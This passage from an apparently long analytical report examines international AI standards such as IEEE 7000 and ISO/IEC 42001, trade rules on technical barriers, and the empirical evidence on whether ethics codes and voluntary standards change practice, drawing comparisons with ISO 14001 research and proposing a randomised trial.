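Using the same bias tests in every country would be a mistake, because software could pass an American test and still discriminate in China and Singapore. American researchers often check hiring for racial bias by changing the name on a CV. In China, a more useful test might change the applicant's household registration, which marks people as rural or urban. In Singapore, it might compare Chinese, Malay and Indian names.

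Local rules also let governments learn from one another. Colorado may find out whether explanations and human review help rejected applicants, and Singapore may find out whether voluntary testing helps them. Schiff warns that uniformity for its own sake could discourage such experiments and make rules less relevant to local needs. Wijkström and McDaniels point out that people in different countries can legitimately want different levels of protection.

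Letting countries apply a standard differently teaches little if nobody measures the results, and what gets called "local values" may just be what employers want. Differences in how countries test for discrimination are much easier to defend than differences in whether employers read a 45-year-old's application.

### The trade rule on international standards

The main legal pressure on countries to align their technical regulations with international standards comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to use relevant international standards "as a basis" for their technical regulations, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. A regulation that follows the international standard and pursues one of the aims named in the agreement is presumed not to be an unnecessary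 obstacle to trade, though other governments can try to rebut that presumption.

Wijkström and McDaniels, who worked at the WTO, show how much room this rule leaves governments. A government can argue that a standard is not relevant, or that the country needs more protection than the standard offers. It can also use a standard as a basis without copying it word for word. Developing countries do not have to use standards that don't suit their development, financial or trade needs. The rule applies only once a government decides to regulate, so Singapore breaks no trade rule by keeping AI Verify voluntary.

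Governments often argue over these escape routes. By November 2012, they had raised 364 concerns about one another's measures in the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade, and 129 of these involved international standards. In about 90 per cent of those 129, one government challenged another's use of such standards.

The rule also has a gap for AI because the agreement covers only goods. It applies to a hospital scanner with built-in AI, but the CV-ranking software may count as a service if employers use it online, and WTO rules on technical standards for services are weaker.

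### Which bodies count as international

*What are International Standards?* points out that the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade also doesn't identify the bodies whose standards count as international. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health names three such bodies. In 2000 the committee on technical barriers to trade agreed on principles for making international standards. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* lists these as transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries.

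Governments still disagree about which organisations qualify as international standard-setters. The United States objected to EU rules on olive oil that followed International Olive Council standards, arguing that the council represented only European and Mediterranean producers. It also criticised the UN's civil aviation agency for deciding by vote rather than by consensus. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to recognise a standard from an organisation that new countries could join only by invitation.

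IEEE (2025) states that its standards arm adheres to the WTO principles. Its working groups are mostly open to people from any country, which supports that claim, but the trade agreement defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, and most voters on the 7000 series are individuals. The United States could argue that IEEE 7001 is an international standard that regulators should use, and the EU could reply that it recognises only ISO, IEC and ITU.

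IEEE 7000 largely avoids this dispute because ISO and IEC adopted it. A regulator could still call it inadequate, since it contains no rule on how accurate hiring software must be.

### Crosswalks and mutual recognition

A crosswalk is a table that matches the clauses of one standard or framework to those of another. NIST has published crosswalks between its AI Risk Management Framework and texts including ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and Singapore's model framework. A company that has documented its training data for NIST's framework can use the crosswalk to find where ISO/IEC 42001 requires similar information.

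Two clauses matched in a crosswalk may differ in strictness or even in meaning. For example, a crosswalk that relied on headings would pair IEEE 7001 with the AI Act's article on transparency, even though the two texts use "transparency" differently.

Crosswalks also can't transfer legal effect from one document to another. Schiff cites ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of a harmonised standard that may bring a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, but it doesn't bring one. Schiff is a specialist, so a busy compliance officer could easily make the same mistake of treating related content as legal recognition.

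Mutual recognition agreements go further, because each country accepts the other's standards or certificates. Schiff considers them badly underused and suggests partial versions, in which a regulator accepts the parts of a foreign assessment that match its own rules and checks the rest. The EU might accept an American test of the CV software's error rates, for example, but still require its own review of human oversight. Regulators would first have to trust the foreign assessors, which is difficult while AI accreditation is so new.

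IEEE has tried something similar without governments. In 2024 it published a joint specification that combines its CertifAIEd criteria with frameworks from the German engineering association VDE and the French group Positive AI. A company could use one assessment to satisfy customers who know any of the three, but meeting the specification does not create a presumption of conformity.

### The Standards Exchange and the summits

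A company needs to find standards before it can compare them. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 proposed an exchange for information about AI standards. At the first International AI Standards Summit in New Delhi that October, IEC, ISO and ITU offered to build a database, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. The database opened on 11 July 2025 with more than 700 entries, including over 100 IEEE standards.

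ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* now lists more than 870 standards and related publications, including unfinished ones. Users can search it by industry and by the human activity an AI system automates. Onoe (2026), in *AI for Good 2026*, reports that the database also covers the European body ETSI and the Korean body TTA.

The maker of the CV software could use the database to find IEEE 7003 on bias, but would still have to ask a lawyer whether Colorado or the EU gives any credit for following it. The database cannot merge overlapping standards or choose between them. *UN adds to global AI governance push with centralized standards database* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the database's own contributors called it only part of a solution for global AI governance.

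The second summit took place in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) gave an advance figure of more than 300 participants from 65 countries, while ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reported about 270 from 49.

In the Seoul Statement, IEC, ISO and ITU committed to take account of AI's social setting when they write standards, to "deepen the understanding" of how standards and human rights affect each other, to include a wider range of people, and to work with companies and governments on training. The attention to human rights is welcome, but the statement has no deadlines or measures of progress. IEEE is not a party to it, and no government agreed to change a law or recognise another country's certificates.

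Cooperation may be easier on AI agents, because they have to interact across borders. At the 2026 AI for Good summit, Onoe, who directs ITU's standards work, announced a new group on how agents can prove their identity and earn trust. But the US government has its own programme on agents' identity, so companies could face two rival protocols. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) links that summer's meetings to a growing split between the US and China.

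China also leads the drafting of 78 international AI standards, in areas such as data governance and how people interact with computers, according to 南方都市报's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report from November. Leading a project gives Chinese experts influence over the first draft, but it does not give China an extra vote at ISO or IEC.

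## Evidence on whether guidelines and standards change practice

No published study appears to measure whether an IEEE AI standard reduces harm to users. Researchers have instead looked at what developers say they would do after reading a code of ethics, how companies work, and how many problems designers can think of. The best evidence on real outcomes comes from factories, where voluntary standards have a much longer record.

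### An experiment with the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it is, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

The participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the other half that its culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. All participants then read 11 dilemmas and, for each, chose one of two actions or answered "unsure".

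Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers to any dilemma. In a dilemma resembling the Volkswagen emissions scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write software that cheats a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it.

Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, but the groups were small. With about 50 people in each, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points on a single dilemma, and could easily have missed a smaller one. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the code added to a general appeal to ethics. And the participants only reported what they would do. They might act differently with a deadline and pressure from a manager.

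Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more than reading the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who recognised the story would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the story changed anyone's mind, but it is a reason to test whether real cases teach ethics better than principles do.

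McNamara and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in other fields, several of which found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code. Their own result gives reason not to expect much from a document that people read once. It is weaker evidence about IEEE 7000, which requires meetings, records and named decision-makers.

### Companies compared with EAD

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. The companies ranged from a healthcare software firm with fewer than 25 employees to a consultancy with more than 100,000. All six interviewees considered ethics useful to their organisation, but none said their organisation took ethics into account in its AI development practices.

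Their companies still did some of what EAD recommends, without calling it ethics. Four of the five had taken steps to record who made which decisions, mostly through documentation and audits. The interviewees disagreed with EAD about how much users need to know. One, whose software gave suggestions to paper-mill workers, thought the workers had no need to understand how it worked internally. Yet the interviewees generally expected users to judge the output critically and take the main responsibility for acting on it.

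Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that regulation forces developers to consider ethical issues and raises their awareness of those issues. The interview behind this conclusion supports only the first claim. The healthcare developer said that because the rules were already so clear, the team would "think about these things [ethics] even less".

The same researchers followed up with a survey of 249 people at 211 software companies, 106 of which developed AI. More than half of the companies were Finnish. *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) reports that 48 per cent of the organisations had a fallback plan for irregular behaviour by their systems. About half believed that nobody could misuse their system. Of those who answered the question on documentation, 26 per cent said it was scarce or did not exist.

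The companies that developed AI gave much the same answers as those that didn't. Vakkuri and colleagues inferred that AI ethics guidelines had not noticeably affected practice. The results fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because the survey covered a single point in time and did not compare companies that used EAD with those that didn't. EAD's First Edition had also been out for only about a year.

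Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they describe companies before ChatGPT, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and the publication of most of IEEE's 7000 series.

### Tests of newer guidelines

More recent research often examines whether practitioners can use a guideline rather than whether it changes what they build. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) presents a guideline for software teams and reports ratings from 11 practitioners. They found it understandable and relevant, but their views on its feasibility varied with how their teams worked. They also saw it as an explicit version of what they already did, which should make it easy to adopt but suggests that it may not change their practice much.

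*RAI Guidelines* (2023) tested 22 guidelines for responsible AI but acknowledges that its results do not directly show whether the guidelines work. It also warns that, without the right incentives, AI professionals may avoid the guidelines because they fear being responsible for their actions.

*Ethical Concerns of Generative AI and Mitigation Strategies* (Huang, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on large language models, found a similar shortage of testing. Of the 39 papers it examined, 13 included some empirical evaluation. The other 26 proposed ways to deal with ethical problems without testing them.

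Catapang, who criticised the IEEE 7000 series for lacking enforceable controls, has published a plan for testing his own alternative. The plan sets the criteria for success in advance, which makes it harder to explain away a poor result. He has not yet reported results, so his numerical thresholds, like the standards he criticises, are unproven.

### Experiments on eliciting values

Bednar and Spiekermann's *The Power of Ethics* (2023) provides the most detailed evidence on the method behind IEEE 7000. They asked 71 master's students in information systems to plan one of three products: an app for bicycle couriers, a smart teddy bear or the Austrian telemedicine service.

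The students began with a product roadmap, a common planning technique in which a company lists future features based on technology, competitors and users' needs. They then had six hours of teaching on the three moral theories used in IEEE 7000 and analysed the same product again, once with each theory. The researchers counted an idea only the first time a participant mentioned it, so the right-hand column shows what the theories added. Students on the telemedicine case worked in teams, and each team counts as one participant.

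| Average per participant | Product roadmap | Added with moral theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible harms** | 0 | 10.0 |
| **Groups of people affected** | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| **Ideas related to a value** | 5.4 | 17.8 |

Much of the large difference in harms probably comes from the instructions. The roadmap task asked for product ideas, while the task on consequences explicitly asked for benefits and harms. The students also did the roadmap first, so they knew the product better when they reached the theories, and they then had three rounds to think of new ideas. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that they did not randomise the order and advise caution in interpreting the statistics.

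A fairer test would randomly assign half the students to use the three theories and the other half to spend the same amount of time answering the question "Who could this product hurt, and how?" If both groups found the same harms, companies could look for them without using the theories.

Some evidence suggests that the theories contribute more than the plain question would. The question about character produced 44 of the 47 virtues the students identified. The question about duties produced the fewest new value-related ideas, an average of 2.5 compared with 9.3 for consequences. But students always answered the duties question last, and ideas they had already mentioned weren't counted, so the experiment can't show which theory is most productive.

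All the theories produced few ideas about the environment, which accounted for only about 1 per cent of the value-related ideas in the ethical analysis. Students planned an electronic toy without considering what would happen to it once children outgrew it. IEEE 7000 includes the environment among its criteria for ranking values, so a company using it might notice such an omission later.

More ideas don't necessarily make a better product. The students didn't build anything, and nobody checked whether the harms they named were common or serious in real products. A company must identify a harm before it can deliberately prevent it, but it can still ignore the harm or choose a control that doesn't work.

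### The standard's authors as evaluators

*Bridging ethics and technology design* (Bednar, 2023) records that Spiekermann, who wrote the first draft of IEEE 7000, also supervised her co-author's doctorate. This doesn't make their results wrong, and they published unflattering ones, such as the neglect of the environment. But they chose what to compare the method with, and a weak comparison makes any method look good, so an independent team should repeat the experiment.

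There is also less evidence than the number of publications suggests. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), by the same two researchers, appears to use the same 71 students. It found that the students gave too much attention to individual values and to values already prominent in public debate. The telemedicine service is also the best-documented case study of the standard.

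Spiekermann and Winkler report that participants in their case studies identified an average of 16 to 19 values each. Such studies show that people can carry out the early steps, and they reveal practical problems, but they can't show what the same company would have done without the standard. For example, the telemedicine start-up abandoned its plan for doctors to rate one another after doctors' associations refused to cooperate, and they might well have refused even if nobody had analysed the plan's effect on doctors' character.

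*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that the credibility of an evaluation method should rest on evidence of what it can assess, not only on its origin or how widely people use it. The same should apply to design standards. ISO and IEC's adoption of IEEE 7000 shows that national standards bodies accepted the text, but adoption did not require evidence that the standard makes products less harmful.

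### Thirty years of ISO 14001

ISO 14001, first published in 1996, is a management-system standard for reducing a company's effect on the environment. The company sets its own environmental goals, assigns responsibility for them, trains staff and checks progress. The standard sets no limit on pollution, so it is closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to IEEE 7000.

Comparing certified factories with uncertified ones would be misleading, because cleaner factories may be more likely to seek certification. Suppose certified factories emit an average of 80 tonnes of a pollutant a year and uncertified ones 100. If the certified factories emitted 83 tonnes before certification and the others 100, certification accounts for at most 3 of the 20 tonnes. Those 3 tonnes might have been cut without certification if the managers who chose it were also planning to replace old equipment.

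In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and modeled the decision to seek certification. Certified facilities still reduced their emissions more than the others. This is decent evidence that a standard without pollution limits can help, though no statistical model can fully account for managers' unrecorded plans.

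Other studies are less encouraging. In 2018, Boiral and colleagues reviewed 94 studies of ISO 14001. Most reported environmental benefits, but many relied on what managers said about their own companies. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that certified facilities that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly. The certificate alone doesn't show a buyer how well a facility has implemented the standard.

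The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows that a voluntary scheme can coincide with worse results. For about its first 15 years, the programme did not require outside certification. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. In a separate study, they found that membership substantially reduced accidents. Because companies chose whether to join, both studies used outside pressures that made joining more likely but should not have directly affected pollution or accidents.

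This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI companies may follow voluntary standards more closely when failures would annoy paying customers than when they would harm outsiders. For example, a vendor of hiring software would have a strong commercial reason to prevent crashes, but a weaker one to find qualified applicants whom the software wrongly rejects.

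Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly selected polluting factories to have auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, instead of choosing and paying their own. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. These audits were required by law, unlike voluntary certification, but AI certifiers whose clients choose and pay them face the same conflict of interest.

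### From factories to AI

The research on factories suggests that ISO/IEC 42001 certification could improve how some companies behave, especially those that use the standard in daily work, but it doesn't show by how much. American factories above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public inventory, so researchers can compare certified factories with uncertified ones. No similar inventory covers wrongful rejections by hiring software or tumours missed by AI tools.

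The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Researchers could use these reports if the authorities shared them, but the number of reports would be hard to interpret, because a company with good monitoring might find and report more incidents than a careless rival.

The factories in Potoski and Prakash's study also had to obey the Clean Air Act, so an environmental management system could help them meet limits that inspectors enforced. Where no law limits the harm an AI system may cause, the company sets its own target for its management system. Software also changes faster than a factory, so a measured improvement may disappear with the next update.

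### Ethics as a substitute for regulation

Critics call it "ethics washing" when companies or governments promote ethical principles to appear responsible or avoid binding rules. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner warned that companies could present voluntary ethics as an alternative to law and choose whichever principles suited them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a related charge in 2019, after serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI. He wrote that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists, and that it had softened proposed "red lines", including one against government systems that score citizens, into "critical concerns".

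This criticism is serious for guidelines that ask for little and have no means of enforcement. Most of the 634 programmes in the Arizona State University survey had no such means. The criticism is weaker as a general claim that guidelines prevent regulation. The EU adopted the AI Act five years after the expert group published its guidelines, and the Act cites them in its preamble and bans social scoring. Similarly, Johnson and Bowman describe how consensus standards in nanotechnology filled gaps in the rules and ultimately influenced national policy. Governments might still have acted sooner in either case without voluntary texts.

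Voluntary commitments also appear to work better alongside law. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep promises to regulate themselves when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most need inspection, were less likely to keep their promises. This supports using standards to help companies meet legal duties, but it is a strong argument against replacing inspectors with promises.

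Whether a company is ethics washing depends on what it does with its principles. A company that follows IEEE 7000, cancels a profitable product because of the resulting analysis and supports independent inspection is taking the standard seriously. The accusation is fair if a company cites the standard while lobbying against any legal duty to test for bias, even if its Value Register is in perfect order.

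### Mittelstadt's argument and the replies

Many sets of AI principles borrow from medical ethics, but the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that AI development lacks four things that help principles work in medicine. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, have a long professional history that defines good conduct, use proven methods for turning principles into practice, and answer to courts and professional bodies. Software developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of users, and they rarely need a licence.

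Mittelstadt concluded that agreement on broad principles could hide deep disagreement about what they require. For example, two companies can both endorse fairness while one wants equal error rates for men and women and the other wants equal selection rates. Spiekermann and Winkler quote his complaint that the difficult work of turning values into good practices "is kicked down the road like the proverbial can", and offer value-based engineering as a way to do that work.

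Their reply addresses only one of Mittelstadt's four points, and only in part. IEEE 7000 does give companies a method for turning a value into a requirement, but he asked for proven methods, and the evidence for this one so far comes mainly from its designers' own students. The standard also can't take away a negligent developer's licence or make a company put users' interests first.

Another reply is that the comparison makes medicine look better than it is. Doctors have had ethical codes for centuries and still cause scandals, and hospitals rely on procedures and inspections as well as on doctors' character. AI companies could adopt similar safeguards without waiting for software development to become a profession. Mittelstadt would probably agree with much of this, since he wanted more attention to organisations and proposed licensing developers of high-risk AI. He argues against relying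 on principles "alone", and law and independent checks are the obvious additions.

### A study that could measure harm

The most convincing test of IEEE 7000 would be a randomised trial. A public funder could recruit companies about to develop hiring software and randomly assign half of them to follow the standard with a trained Value Lead. The others would get the same money and staff time for an ordinary product review, so that extra attention alone could not explain any difference between the groups.

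A year after launch, independent recruiters would re-examine a random sample of rejected applications without knowing which group the software came from. The main outcome, fixed in advance, would be the proportion of qualified applicants whom the software had wrongly rejected. The researchers would compare the groups as originally assigned, including companies that gave up on the standard or followed it superficially. If they left those companies out, they would be comparing the most committed users of IEEE 7000 with everyone in the other group.

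The trial would need about 63 companies in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fairly large effect of half a standard deviation. Finding that many may be hard, although a government that buys a lot of software could help by making participation a condition of its contracts. The trial would also miss harms that recruiters can't see in an application, such as an applicant's distress at never learning why they were rejected, so the researchers should interview applicants too.

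A smaller experiment could test part of IEEE 7001 much sooner. Researchers could stage 40 robot accidents with known causes and randomly give investigators either a log of only the robot's movements or one that also records its decisions and reasons. Fuller logs could help engineers prevent later accidents, but if they didn't help investigators find the causes in this experiment, there would be little reason to make companies pay for them.
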